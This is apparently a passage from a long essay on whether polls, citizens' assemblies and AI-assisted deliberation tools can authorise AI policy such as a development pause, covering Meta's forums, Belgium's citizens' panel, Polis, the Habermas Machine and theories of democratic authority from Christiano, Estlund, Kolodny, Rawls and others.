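YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. Fewer than four in ten of those it then invited completed the process, so the final group was 9.4% of the people interviewed. Chang and colleagues say that weighting lets the results generalise to each country's population. However, weighting on age and education can't correct for participants being unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

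The most consistent change concerned chatbots that use people's past conversations without telling them. Support fell in every country.

| | In favour before | In favour after | Change in average rating | Change compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% | −1.06 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 34% | 25% | −0.91 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 45% | 38% | −0.70 | −0.49 |
| United States | 44% | 34% | −0.97 | −0.60 |

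American participants' average rating fell by 0.97 points. Ratings also fell among American controls, who had only filled in two surveys, so nearly two-fifths of the participants' drop would probably have happened without the forum. In the United States, support for using past conversations rose from 67% to 78% on the condition that users know about it and can delete the conversations.

Most other opinions changed little. The researchers compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. They point out that an opinion people still hold after hearing the counterarguments is also a considered judgement, so little change doesn't mean the deliberation failed.

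Some of the movement may be a statistical artefact. In Germany, five of the eight significant changes concerned proposals on which participants and controls had already differed significantly before the event, and all five were toward closing that gap. When two groups differ partly by chance in one survey, they tend to be closer in the next, even without deliberation.

Meta's use of the results is hard to trace. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says its teams were reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work. The company credits an earlier forum, on harassment in virtual worlds, with a specific product change, a tool called mute assist that detects speech automatically. In 2025, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results.

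### The Belgian citizens' panel

While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, its government convened 60 residents, drawn by lot, to discuss the future of AI in Europe. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), they met for three weekends. They saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, questioned experts, chose their own sub-themes and wrote nine key messages. They voted on whether to include each message in the report, and nearly everyone approved all nine. One member abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

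Participants also answered the same questionnaire at the start and end. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The comparison has no control group, and the organisers say it applies only to the people who took part. The fall in concern about jobs is odd, because the panel warned in its message on work of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions.

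Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, offer a less flattering explanation for the change in attitudes. They observed the panel in person and report that the organisers, worried about how critical participants were in the early sessions, changed the selection of experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. Petit and Oleart also say that participants received no initial briefing on what AI was, and that the experts included no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. They conclude that the panel created support for existing EU policies that suited large technology companies.

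There is strong evidence that organisers influenced the process, but the panel's conclusions were less friendly to industry than this account suggests. Its members called AI monopolies unsustainable and a danger to democracy, and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining. The presidency's press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, acknowledged some distance between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

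The panel's effect on policy is unclear, partly because the organisers asked for a vision rather than recommendations. The government intended the panel's messages to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, describes the messages as a general direction to follow. A government could agree with "help people without replacing them" and still adopt almost any policy on employment.

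### Forums and assemblies since 2025

Recent deliberations have covered more of AI policy, though few have dealt with its most disputed questions. In October 2025, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups. Because the poll dealt with actual provisions in a law, legislators could learn more from it than from a discussion of general principles.

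A month later, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, in the United States and India, were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to such tasks if users had to approve the agent's action before it was completed.

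Also in November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland took part in a citizens' assembly on AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that they made 20 proposals and wrote in their opening message that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes another recent panel, in which about 150 randomly selected EU citizens discussed democratic resilience over three months, with AI among the topics. They made 23 recommendations, which the European Commission said would inform its work.

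Of these events, the Swiss assembly came closest to the argument for slowing AI, but it only made an observation about speed and did not decide for or against a pause. Project Save the World, a peace group based in Canada, held a five-week inquiry into the risks of AI in late 2025. According to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the participants were members who had signed up, so their recommendations can't show what a cross-section of the public would conclude.

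None of the deliberations described here was about population ethics, so they can't show whether people would still judge populations by their averages, or give suffering extra weight, after hearing the objections. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants moved towards totalism when told to think hard, but they thought alone and were given no new information.

The forums also do little more than polls to settle priorities. Rose (2026) observes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that most people want action on AI but few agree on what should come first. Participants in the 2023 Meta forum rated most proposals separately, as respondents do in most polls.

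### Learning or influence

A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not that it changed them for good reasons. A one-sided briefing would also change participants' views while the control group's stayed the same.

One test of deliberation is whether participants learned anything. The 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey who took part in Meta's October 2024 forum understood some facts about AI better afterwards. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, they still had trouble with technical matters such as why chatbots produce false statements. Even when participants learn facts, organisers may still have influenced them by choosing which facts to teach.

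Separate deliberations can move opinion in different directions. In the 2023 forum, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States. In the 2024 forum, agreement with a similar statement fell. The countries, briefings and technology were all different, so it may be that neither group was misled. But it would be risky to cite either result as what informed people think about AI and loneliness.

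Discussion can also push people towards each other's views without improving those views. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie organised discussions among residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, with each group drawn from a single city. After discussing climate change and other issues, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Deliberative polls try to prevent this with mixed groups, moderators and balanced briefings. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 21 such polls and found little consistent movement towards extremes or towards the views of advantaged participants. This supports the method, although Fishkin, who invented it, was one of the researchers.

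The sponsor's choice of question is harder to correct. Meta's 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* then reported that the public in the participating regions supported a vision for personalised AI. Participants could reject particular proposals, but Meta had not asked them whether companies should build such agents at all. For the 2025 forum, outside organisations including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance. These checks could improve the answers to the companies' questions, but they don't let participants choose the questions.

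One remedy is to let citizens choose the topics. In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent council of 24 people chosen by lot has selected subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations. An event in Edinburgh led to a proposal for a standing citizens' assembly on AI in Britain. That assembly could work similarly if its members set its agenda.

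Organisers could separate learning from influence more directly by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, for example one by supporters of a pause and one by opponents. If both groups ended up with similar views, the choice of briefing would be unlikely to explain them.

### Group statements produced with software

Assemblies are expensive, and only a few dozen people can draft a text together. Several research teams have used software to find or write statements that a much larger group can accept.

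Polis is an online system in which participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but can't reply to each other. The software treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension per statement, compresses that space into two dimensions, and groups people who vote alike. It then looks for statements that every group tends to support. In simplified form, it scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it.

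Suppose Polis finds one group of 800 people and another of 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small group agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall, but multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives it a score of only 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group agrees with has less support overall but scores 0.49. The score therefore favors statements that both groups support, and it gives a small group much more influence than a majority vote would. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the groups reflect real divisions or just who happened to take part.

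In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements and turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

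Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. That is a clearer effect than most deliberations on AI have had, but the company decided which principle to adopt. Participants also voted without a briefing, access to experts or discussion, so their votes were more like answers to a poll with questions written by the public than considered opinions.

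The "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, goes further by writing the statements itself. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in the journal *Science* in 2024. It works in several stages:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be lowered.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
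3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule that selects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, combines the predicted rankings.
4. Members rate the leading statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members choose between them.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges found them clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also gave dissenters' criticisms extra weight, so the system did not simply repeat the majority's view.

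A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were paid participants, not professionals. The researchers note that the system can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. If everyone in a group believes the same falsehood, the system may write a false statement that they all like. A statement that everyone accepts may also be too vague to rank one policy above another.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) adds safeguards to a similar method. A language model drafts policy clauses from points of agreement. Experts and the public then revise the draft, and a final public vote lets participants reject what the model wrote on their behalf.

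People seem cautious about giving such statements authority. The Collective Intelligence Project runs surveys called Global Dialogues, in which participants around the world give their own views and vote on other people's. In the ninth round, 38% of those asked said AI should be used to find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on the common ground it found. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, and 67% were under 35. The organisers say the survey is not a nationally representative poll, so it can't show what the world thinks. But even this young and digitally engaged group mostly wanted AI to help with decisions rather than make them.

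### Lafont's objection

Suppose a representative assembly set its own agenda, heard the best arguments and concluded that governments should pause AI development. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that its conclusion should still not bind everyone else.

Lafont's argument starts from the change that deliberation is supposed to produce. Participants begin with roughly the same views as the public, but may no longer share them once they have considered the issue. If a government then acts on their conclusion, everyone else has to obey an opinion they don't hold and have not had the chance to examine, which Lafont calls blind deference. Petit and Oleart quote her as writing, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many."

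Fishkin answers that the result shows what the public would think under better conditions, which gives it some claim to be followed. But a citizen who would change her mind after deliberating has not yet done so. She also can't tell from the result which side she would have taken. If an assembly supports a pause by 70 to 30, she might have ended up among the 30, especially if her values differ from those of most members.

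Defenders of assemblies also point out that citizens already defer to legislators on most subjects. This shows that deference alone isn't the problem, but voters can remove a legislator who ignores them, and they have no such power over 60 assembly members who met for three weekends and then disbanded.

Lafont would keep mini-publics because she thinks they can challenge a settled majority, monitor officials, or alert the public to an issue that few people have discussed. An assembly on AI could report which arguments changed its members' minds, and everyone else could judge those arguments. This would help set an agenda without anyone having to accept the assembly's answer.

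An assembly can also inform voters before they decide. In 2010 Oregon began convening panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters to study ballot measures and write a page for the official voters' pamphlet. One panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure to lengthen minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. John Gastil and colleagues found in an experiment that people who read the panel's page were much less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, so the panel's advice did not replace the public's decision.

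Governments can put the recommendations of a citizens' assembly to a referendum. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system by 146 votes to 7. The proposal won 57.7% in a referendum the following year but failed because it needed 60%. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising the law on abortion, and 66% of voters chose in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. In both cases the assembly shaped the question and voters could reject the proposal.

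Other proposals try to bring more people into the discussion. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin suggested a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups before a national election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether AI-assisted moderators could make large-scale deliberation more practical. In a smaller trial on social care in the London borough of Camden, described in Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, organisers consulted over 1,200 residents, then asked 41 of them to deliberate. The organisers took the group's ideas back to the wider public before the group reached its conclusions. This step gives other residents a chance to object, although many will not take it.

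Linking an assembly on a pause in AI development to a vote would be difficult in the United States, which has no national referendums. An assembly could help write a ballot measure in a state that allows them, but a state can't impose a national pause, let alone the international one that Krueger wants. At the national level, an assembly's recommendations would have to persuade Congress and the president, or voters choosing between candidates who disagree about many other things.

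## What turns a preference into an authorisation

Suppose most Americans favoured a pause in AI development, still favoured it after hearing the best objections, and ranked it above other aims. The government would then know what the public wanted and have a reason to act. But people can agree about something without having decided it, and political philosophers disagree about what would turn their agreement into permission for the government to act.

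Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why permission matters. If everybody knew which values were correct, a government or company could justify its rules by showing that they followed from those values. But reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether there are correct ones, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic procedures hope to fill it with a political justification, so that a rule binds people because they had a say in it, even if nobody can prove it right. Steingrüber and Baum write about the values developers build into AI systems, but population ethics has the same gap. Vinding has no proof that preventing vast suffering matters most, so it is attractive to appeal to what representative institutions would do.

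### Doing what citizens want

On the simplest account, a public preference is enough for a mandate, because a democratic government should do what its citizens want, and an accurate poll shows what they want. Political scientists use the term "responsiveness" for the match between public opinion and policy. This account gives polls their largest role, because they can measure opinion on single issues and between elections.

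In *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015), the political theorist Andrew Sabl writes that researchers who measure American politics often treat responsiveness as a key sign of a healthy democracy and cite "democratic theory" in support. Almost all democratic theorists, however, reject responsiveness as a standard. *On Democratic Responsiveness* takes a position in between, following the political scientist Leonardo Morlino. Morlino includes competitive elections in his minimal definition of democracy, but treats responsiveness as one of five dimensions on which working democracies can be better or worse.

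Scudder and Grillos, replying to an article by Christopher Wlezien, argue that neither full responsiveness nor any other level is ideal. When people disagree, a policy that responds to one group disappoints another. A majority might also want to strip a minority of its political rights, or might hold an opinion because of false information. Scudder and Grillos recommend also looking at "uptake", meaning whether officials gave people's views fair consideration. Someone who loses after a fair hearing has less to complain about than someone whom officials ignored. An opinion poll offers little uptake, since respondents can't explain their answers and nobody replies to them.

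Sabl thinks theorists should learn from empirical researchers to respect the opinions citizens actually hold, and to worry about evidence that the median voter may have little independent effect on policy. Scudder and Grillos agree that a persistent mismatch between opinion and policy is a warning sign. If Congress rejected AI oversight for ten years while steady majorities asked for it, citizens could reasonably suspect that someone else had more influence than they did. The polls would be evidence of a fault in the procedure, even if no single poll could have obliged Congress to act.

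### An equal say

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democracy has authority because it treats people publicly as equals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally.
2. People disagree about what this involves, and their judgements tend to favour their own interests and experience.
3. If one person's judgement settled the matter, the others could not see that society was treating them as equals.
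4. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way that all of them can see.

Christiano thinks that someone who ignores a democratic decision puts their own judgement above everyone else's. He also thinks that the authority of democratic decisions has limits, because a majority that takes away a minority's basic rights no longer treats that minority as equals.

A poll of 1,000 people gives a say to about one American adult in 260,000. Its defenders could answer that random selection is also a form of equality, because everyone has the same chance of being asked. But volunteer panels aren't randomly selected, and even people in a random sample have no say over what they are asked. In the AI Policy Institute's poll on data centres, support for a ban depended heavily on which alternative the institute offered.

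The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects Christiano's starting point. He thinks nobody has a basic right to a share of power over others, and that we should choose whichever procedure best protects everyone's rights in the long run. On his view, it isn't a decisive objection to using a poll that it leaves most people out. But majority support doesn't authorise anything by itself either, so someone who wants to base a mandate on a poll can't rely on Arneson's view.

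Niko Kolodny's two-part article "Rule Over None" (2014) starts from the objection to having a superior. A king who commissioned a perfect poll every week and always did what the majority wanted would still be above his subjects, because he could stop listening whenever he liked. For Kolodny, people avoid this subordination when they have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Poll respondents have influence only if someone more powerful decides to pay attention.

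Kolodny's account has trouble with representative government, where a senator has far more influence over AI law than a voter does. One reply is that voters have an equal opportunity to choose and remove the senator. That makes her power less like a king's, but between elections she can still ignore a poll, as a king can. So most existing democracies, like government by poll, may fail a strict version of Kolodny's standard.

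### Procedures that tend to be right

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that democratic laws have authority because the procedure behind them tends to produce better decisions than chance, in a way that all reasonable points of view could accept. He thinks equality isn't enough, because a coin flip also gives every side the same chance, and few people would want a government to set AI policy that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where a verdict has force even when the jury makes a mistake, because trials tend to get the answer right. He also denies that expertise alone gives anyone the right to rule, and asks would-be expert rulers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a bystander who happens to know the truth about a case has no right to lock anybody up.

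Whether a poll tends to be right depends on the respondents. The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 independent voters, the majority is right about 90% of the time if each voter is right 52% of the time, but only about 10% of the time if each is right 48% of the time. Slanted wording can push respondents' chance of choosing correctly below 50%, and because it pushes many of them in the same direction, it also makes their errors dependent.

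Steingrüber and Baum raise two more problems with using the theorem to defend democracy. The theorem could also support relying on a panel of experts, each of whom may be more likely to be right than a member of the public. It also assumes that there is a correct answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, but philosophers dispute whether there is a correct answer to how much weight suffering should get.

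Estlund expects good decisions to come mainly from people thinking together, as a jury does, and doesn't rely on the theorem. His view favours a deliberative poll over an ordinary one. Critics have asked why, if good decisions matter, better-informed people shouldn't have more votes. Estlund replies that reasonable people could reject any particular list of who is better informed. But reasonable people could also doubt that elections do better than chance, so his standard might rule out democracy as well.

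### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that, at least on constitutional matters and basic justice, citizens who use state power over one another owe each other reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral philosophy. On this view, a government may justify a law by saying that it protects people's lives, but not by saying that it does God's will. Gerald Gaus and others defended a looser version, in which each person must have sufficient reason to accept a rule, but different people can have different reasons.

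Under either version, polls don't measure what justifies a policy. If 90% of people supported a policy for reasons that the other 10% could reasonably reject, that support would not justify it to the 10%. Surveys can still indicate which aims people share. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about developers adjusting what AI systems produce. Support was strongest when the aim was accuracy or safety, and weaker for reducing bias and for having AI depict the world as it should be, especially in Germany. Even the popular aims would still need justifying to the people who didn't support them.

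The case for slowing AI begins with protecting human life, a reason almost anyone could accept. But people disagree about how large the danger is, and Rawls allowed citizens to rely on scientific conclusions only when these are not controversial. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a government from acting on any disputed forecast of catastrophe, even a well-argued one.

Claims about population ethics are harder to justify. A government could cite the badness of extreme suffering as a reason, since nearly everyone accepts it. It would have more difficulty citing the view that one miserable life outweighs three happy ones, or that creating happy people has no value, because many religious people and many utilitarians reject these views for reasons that are not obviously unreasonable. Gaus's version is more permissive. Classical utilitarians, people who are neutral about creating happy lives,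 and people with suffering-focused views all have reasons to avoid a future in which almost everyone is miserable. They could agree on that aim without sharing a theory, but they would not agree to put it ahead of preventing extinction.

Opponents of public justification reply that governments can't avoid the disputed questions. Anyone who calculates the costs of climate change over two centuries must decide how to count people who may never exist, even if the decision is to leave them out. In 2002 the philosopher Steven Wall raised a different objection, that the principle of public justification appears to fail its own test because reasonable people reject it.

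### A poll compared with an election and a referendum

On most of these accounts, authorisation requires more than public agreement with a priority, and an election or a referendum meets more of the other requirements than a poll does.

| | Opinion poll | Election | Referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | People the pollster selects, often from volunteers | Every eligible voter | Every eligible voter |
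| Public contest | Usually none before people answer | Candidates campaign against one another | Each side campaigns on one question |
| Effect of the answer | No rule attaches one | The winner takes office | The law makes the result binding or advisory |
| Accountability | Respondents can't remove anyone | Voters can remove the winner | Voters can remove the officials who carry out the result |
| Reversal | Anyone can pay for another poll | The next election | Another vote or, in some places, the legislature |

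The effect of the answer may matter most for authorisation, because people give permission deliberately. A respondent who tells a pollster she supports a pause has no reason to think she is imposing one, and she might answer differently if she were.

A small sample doesn't necessarily rule out authorisation. Claudio López-Guerra proposed in 2011 that a country could choose a random group of citizens before each election and let only them vote. Many people would dislike this, but the chosen voters would know what their votes did, and the law would have settled in advance whose votes counted. No law settles which poll counts, so a campaigner who wants to show support for an AI pause can cite the poll with the highest figure, and an opponent can commission another one.

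A mandate must also go to somebody. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 and found that 82% wanted AI or robots managed carefully. But no institution on their list had the confidence of a majority to manage them. Among respondents, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" and 26% in the federal government. These figures are old, but a newer poll could have the same problem. People can want a job done without authorising anybody to do it, whereas voters in an election choose who receives the power.

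Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu point out in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often give coarse-grained results, which don't capture the reasoning behind people's preferences. A ballot paper usually offers only yes or no, without the follow-up questions that a poll can include.

A Swiss vote from 1990 is a useful comparison for campaigners who want a pause in AI. Voters accepted a proposal to stop approving new nuclear plants for ten years, with about 54.5% in favour, and rejected another to give up nuclear power altogether. The result bound the government, it was clear which measure voters had chosen, and the pause had an end date. In 2003 voters decided against extending it.

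Americans also decided on rules directly in the November 2026 votes on data centres. Where a ballot measure has legal force, a county does not need a pollster to interpret it, but the measure authorises only what was on the ballot.

Advisory votes are harder to classify. The 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union was not legally binding, but the government had promised to carry out the result, and 51.9% voted to leave. The Supreme Court ruled the following year that ministers still needed an Act of Parliament to begin the process of leaving. The vote therefore put great political pressure on Parliament, which kept the legal power to act. An opinion poll has no legal force either, and it exerts much less pressure because it involves no campaign, government promise or nationwide vote.

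### Do elections give mandates for policies?

Campaigners could reply that this comparison overrates elections. In 1980 the incoming vice-president said that Ronald Reagan's victory was a mandate for peace, freedom, prosperity and opportunity, among other things. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, noted that Reagan had won 50.9% of the vote and argued that such claims to a mandate are mostly myth.

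Dahl divided the theory of the presidential mandate into four claims. He accepted the first two, that an election gives the winner legal authority and that it shows whom the largest group of voters preferred. The third is that a clear majority preferred the winner because of his policies and wants him to carry them out. The fourth, which depends on the third, is that his policies should prevail when he and Congress disagree. But a ballot doesn't record the voter's reasons, so the result can't establish the third claim.

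Even a landslide gives little evidence that voters chose the winner for particular policies. Dahl cited the political scientist Stanley Kelley's study of Lyndon Johnson's victory in 1964 and Richard Nixon's in 1972. Large majorities of the people who cared about certain issues supported the winner's position on them. Yet no more than 21% of respondents mentioned any one of these policies as a reason for liking Johnson, Nixon or their parties.

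Kelley thought that elections could choose the president while surveys supplied the missing information about why people voted as they did. Dahl accepted that this was possible in principle, but thought it would require a complicated analysis, which might not support the winner's claims and would come long after the winner had made them. The first thorough survey study of a presidential election covered the 1940 race and did not appear until 1944. Exit polls are much faster, but they don't remove the need to work out which issues influenced people's votes.

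Polls are usually better evidence of opinion on a pause than elections, because pollsters can at least ask about it. But polls are a much worse source of authority, because they don't meet Dahl's first claim and elections do. His argument that elections carry no clear message about policy weakens winners' claims to a policy mandate, but it doesn't give a mandate to anyone else, including people who cite a poll in favour of a pause.

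Suppose the homeowner who would like her kitchen repainted has hired a manager to look after the house. He already has the authority to call a decorator, and he knows from her remark how she would like him to use it. He may still decide that the leaking roof comes first. In the same way, Congress can enact a pause because voters elected it, and a poll can give it a reason to do so.

Dahl's conclusion also applies when elected bodies disagree. He thought that winning an election gives presidents and members of Congress the right to pursue their policies by constitutional means, but that none of them has a special right to say what the election meant. If a Democratic majority passed limits on AI after the 2026 midterms and President Trump vetoed them, neither could settle the dispute by claiming to speak for the people.

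### From the Moral Machine to policy

Public values can affect policy without authorising it. In the Moral Machine experiment, Edmond Awad and his colleagues asked people online which of two groups a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They collected about 40 million answers from around the world. Participants preferred to spare people over animals, many over few, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of high social status over those of low status, and women over men.

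Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences, for sparing humans, larger numbers and the young, could be building blocks for discussing machine ethics. The philosopher John Harris called the work "useless" for this purpose, and found it outrageous that mere preferences might decide who lives and who dies. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject both positions in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*.

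One argument against using the strongest preferences is that their strength varies by region. In the countries the study grouped as Eastern, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing people who obeyed the law. Another argument is that some preferences shouldn't count, however strong they are. The study didn't ask whether people would rather save members of their own ethnic group, but smaller studies suggest that some would.

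Ignoring the public has problems too. Moral theories conflict, and a policymaker can pick the one that suits her. Philosophers rely on their own intuitions, and experiments have found that the framing of a question affects those as well. Savulescu and colleagues therefore fear that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They add that in a democracy, public support is a reason to adopt a policy, although other reasons can outweigh it.

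Their procedure adapts Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. In outline, it works like this:

1. Researchers collect public preferences and discard those that depend on wording, mood or misunderstanding. Where possible, they also check what people say against what people do.
2. Deliberators compare the remaining preferences with several serious moral theories. Where feasible, citizens' juries discuss the issue first.
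3. A preference gains weight with each theory that supports it. The deliberators reject a preference that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is.
4. The resulting proposal goes to the democratic process.

The public wants driverless cars to save more people rather than fewer. Utilitarianism and Rawls's own theory both support this preference, so there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. Utilitarians, Kantians and followers of Rawls all reject sparing people because of their sex, so that preference should not shape policy. The question of age is unresolved, because utilitarians and followers of Rawls can give weight to age, but a German government commission has prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition.

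The first step, establishing what people prefer, can be difficult. Savulescu and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives, but people were more willing to buy a car that protected its passengers. They are also reasonably confident that the Moral Machine answers reflect global preferences, even though participants chose to take part and were often young men, because age, sex and other recorded characteristics made almost no difference to the answers. This helps, but people who enjoy online moral dilemmas may differ from others in ways that nobody recorded.

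The procedure's first step would probably discard some of Vinding's evidence, because the samples came from paid online workers and some answers changed when participants reflected. The remaining evidence would show a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject, and Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for such cases. They do want public attitudes to have much more influence on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as population ethics. Vinding's surveys could therefore serve as evidence about what the public values, but the procedure's outcome would still be only a proposal.

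The deliberators have a lot of power in this method, because they decide which preferences look biased and which theories are serious. Savulescu and colleagues would favour theories that moral philosophers take seriously over theories that are merely popular, but admit that leaning too far in this direction would reduce legitimacy. If the deliberators kept the opinions they agreed with and discarded the rest as prejudice, the survey would add only an appearance of public support. Publishing what they discarded, and why, would make this easier to detect. According to Bauer (2026), Savulescu co-leads a major national research programme in Singapore named after the method, collective reflective equilibrium, and AI is one of its fields.

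### Schroeder's filtered values

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder gives public values a narrower role. Scientists have to make some value judgements in their work. For example, researchers who measure the world's burden of disease have to decide how bad blindness is compared with chronic pain. In *Democratic Values* (2021), Schroeder argues that scientists should generally make such choices using the values of the public or its representatives instead of their own. Experts can use more than raw survey answers, filtering out values that conflict with basic justice and refining others that are confused or depend on false beliefs.

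Testing AI models involves similar choices. Suppose a laboratory must decide when to report a model as dangerous, and a survey finds that people consider missing a dangerous model L times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the laboratory should report it when

p × L > 1 − p, or p > 1/(L + 1)

If people consider a missed danger and a false alarm equally bad (L = 1), the laboratory should report any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If they consider a missed danger ten times as bad, it should report any model with more than about a 9% chance of being dangerous. The public's answer changes the reporting threshold substantially, but it gives the laboratory no new powers. Somebody with authority must already have told the laboratory to test models and report on them.

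Schroeder's proposal has the same weakness as that of Savulescu and colleagues, which is that experts could filter out whatever they dislike. It could also require scientists to work with values they strongly reject, a burden Schroeder discussed in 2017. His defence would be stronger where the values come from a legislature, because scientists can then point to someone voters can hold responsible.

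### Himmelreich and his critics

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He raises five objections:

1. The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
2. Participation would duplicate what existing institutions already do.
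3. It takes a lot of time and money, which can itself lead to injustice.
4. The public can overlook moral problems, so participation would create new ones.
5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

He would prefer to make the agencies that carry out government decisions more democratic. This doesn't count against Krueger's demand that Congress act. But if existing institutions already have the authority they need, they don't need a poll to authorise them, and campaigners who cite one are really asking those institutions to change their minds.

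The second objection is weaker for decisions that no public institution makes. Companies choose what to build and which values to train into it, and governments often learn of these choices afterwards. An essay from Publix argues that public debate should go beyond safety and competitiveness to questions such as who funds AI research and who decides what counts as progress. Existing institutions could take up these questions, but they haven't always.

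Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer Himmelreich's first objection by looking at how decision-makers treat people. They argue that decision-makers should give people affected by an AI system a chance to speak and be sincerely willing to consider their needs, whether or not this improves the system. In one experiment they cite, participants saw how an algorithm had divided goods between them. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make it seem fairer, but letting participants discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of groups left the result unchanged.

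Wielinga and Buijsman allow that participants may instead have discovered there was no better division. The experiment also bears on sociological legitimacy, which concerns whether a process seems fair rather than whether it is fair, and a skilful company could make people feel heard while ignoring them. To get from seeming fair to being fair, Wielinga and Buijsman turn to the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who counted it as domination when people have no part in determining the conditions of their own actions. Their argument supports giving people a real voice, but a multiple-choice poll gives them very little.

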